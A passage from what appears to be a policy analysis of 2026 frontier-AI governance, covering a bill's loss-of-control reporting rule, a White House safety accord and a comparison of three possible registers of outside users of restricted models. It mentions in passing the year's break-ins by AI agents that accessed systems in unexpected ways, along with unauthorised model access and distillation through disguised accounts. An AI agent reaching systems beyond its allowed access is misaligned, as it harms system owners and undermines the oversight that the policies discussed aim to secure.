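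The bill also requires developers to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This rule might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would have made little difference because OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it. As under California's law, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the Discord group, because the bill's rule on unauthorised access covers only a model's weights.

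The Commerce Secretary could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including its use by particular people. A final order would have to state the facts and reasons in writing, and Congress would receive every order. Such a rule would have required the government to explain its June ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it based the ban on a different kind of risk.

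### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and says the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation.

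On 3 December officials and the companies set some dates, which CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They will also announce how they plan to introduce the internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls in place. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

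The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This responds to the year's break-ins by AI agents, but it does not address who can use the models. The announced schedule includes no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

### Three possible registers of outside users

None of these proposals includes a register of the organisations that use restricted models. The comparison below is therefore reasoning from the cases of 2026, not the finding of a published study. It assumes that each developer must record every outside organisation with direct access to a restricted model, the date access began and who approved it. There are three obvious ways to use such records:

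- A **public register** would name the organisations, perhaps after a delay.
- A **confidential register** would give the names to a regulator.
- **Published totals** would show how many organisations there were in each sector and country.

Security is the strongest objection to naming users, and may be why Anthropic left most Glasswing partners unnamed. Delaying disclosure would give partners time to repair their software before attackers learned who they were. With a 90-day delay, the launch partners' names would have been published on 6 July. Water companies and hospitals might need longer. A confidential register would keep the names from the public, but a single theft could expose them all. Publishing only totals, without names, would give attackers very little information.

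Companies may also object that their contracts are confidential. A register need not list the price or the amount of use, but naming a customer may still reveal something about its plans. Delaying publication would help here too. The objection is weaker when the government approves the customers, because the public has an interest in how officials use that power.

Classified work is harder to accommodate. If a public register had no exemption for it, an intelligence agency would probably refuse to use the model or get the law changed. If there were an exemption, the government could use it to hide a contract that was merely embarrassing. One compromise would be to give the names of classified users to the congressional intelligence committees and publish only the number of government users. In April that number could have shown that part of the government was using Mythos Preview, without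 naming the NSA.

### Which cases each register would have revealed

| Case | Public register, 90-day delay | Confidential register | Published totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Glasswing partners | Names, from 6 July | Names, for the regulator only | Number, sectors and countries |
| NSA's use of Mythos Preview | Probably exempt | Known only if the regulator may see classified entries | At most, an unnamed government user |
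| Partners approved in June | Names, from 24 September | Little new if the approving office keeps it | Numbers, without relying on anonymous sources |
| No British access to Mythos 5.1 | Visible from 30 November | Known only to the US regulator | Visible on 1 September |

The public register would have revealed the most, but it would have named the first 20 or so GPT-5.6 Sol customers more than two months after their head start of about two weeks had ended. That would have been too late for competitors to use the names to catch up, though journalists could still have examined whether officials had favoured particular companies.

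A developer could discourage changes to a list that it will release later by publishing a hash of the list on the first day, as Anthropic did with many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Company names are easy to guess, so an outsider could hash likely lists and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer would have to add a long random number to the list before hashing it, and publish that number only when it releases the names. The hash would not prove that the original list was complete.

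A confidential register could help a regulator investigate an attack or ask why a hospital supplier was on the list and its competitor was not, but its value depends on who keeps it. The US government already had the names of the partners it approved in June, and that did not address the fear that officials might favour their allies. To address it, another body, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general, would have to see both the names and the criteria. A US register would not have helped UK AISI unless the US government chose to share it.

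Published totals are the easiest proposal to defend against all three objections. They would have cleared up the press's confusion over whether Glasswing had 150 or 200 members. But a hospital could not use them to find out whether its software supplier has the model, so they would not help its patients.

Even totals can identify an organisation if they are broken down too finely. If about 200 organisations came from 15 countries and ten sectors, a table with every combination would have 150 cells, with an average of 1.3 organisations in each. A single entry under British telecoms would point to BT or one of a few competitors. Publishing separate tables for countries and sectors would help, as would hiding very small numbers. But if only one number is hidden, a reader can work it out by subtracting the others from the total.

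All three registers would have missed the Discord group, which was not an approved user, and the customer whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude. A register of restricted models would not cover the disguised accounts that Chinese developers used for distillation, because those accounts were on models for general sale. A register also would not have exposed Fable 5's hidden limits or a reseller's cheap substitute, because those cases concerned which service a known customer received.

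A register would also miss internal deployment unless developers had to record their own staff as users. With that rule, a confidential register that required immediate entries would have shown Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. It would also have shown when OpenAI started using its long-running model internally, a date the company still has not published.
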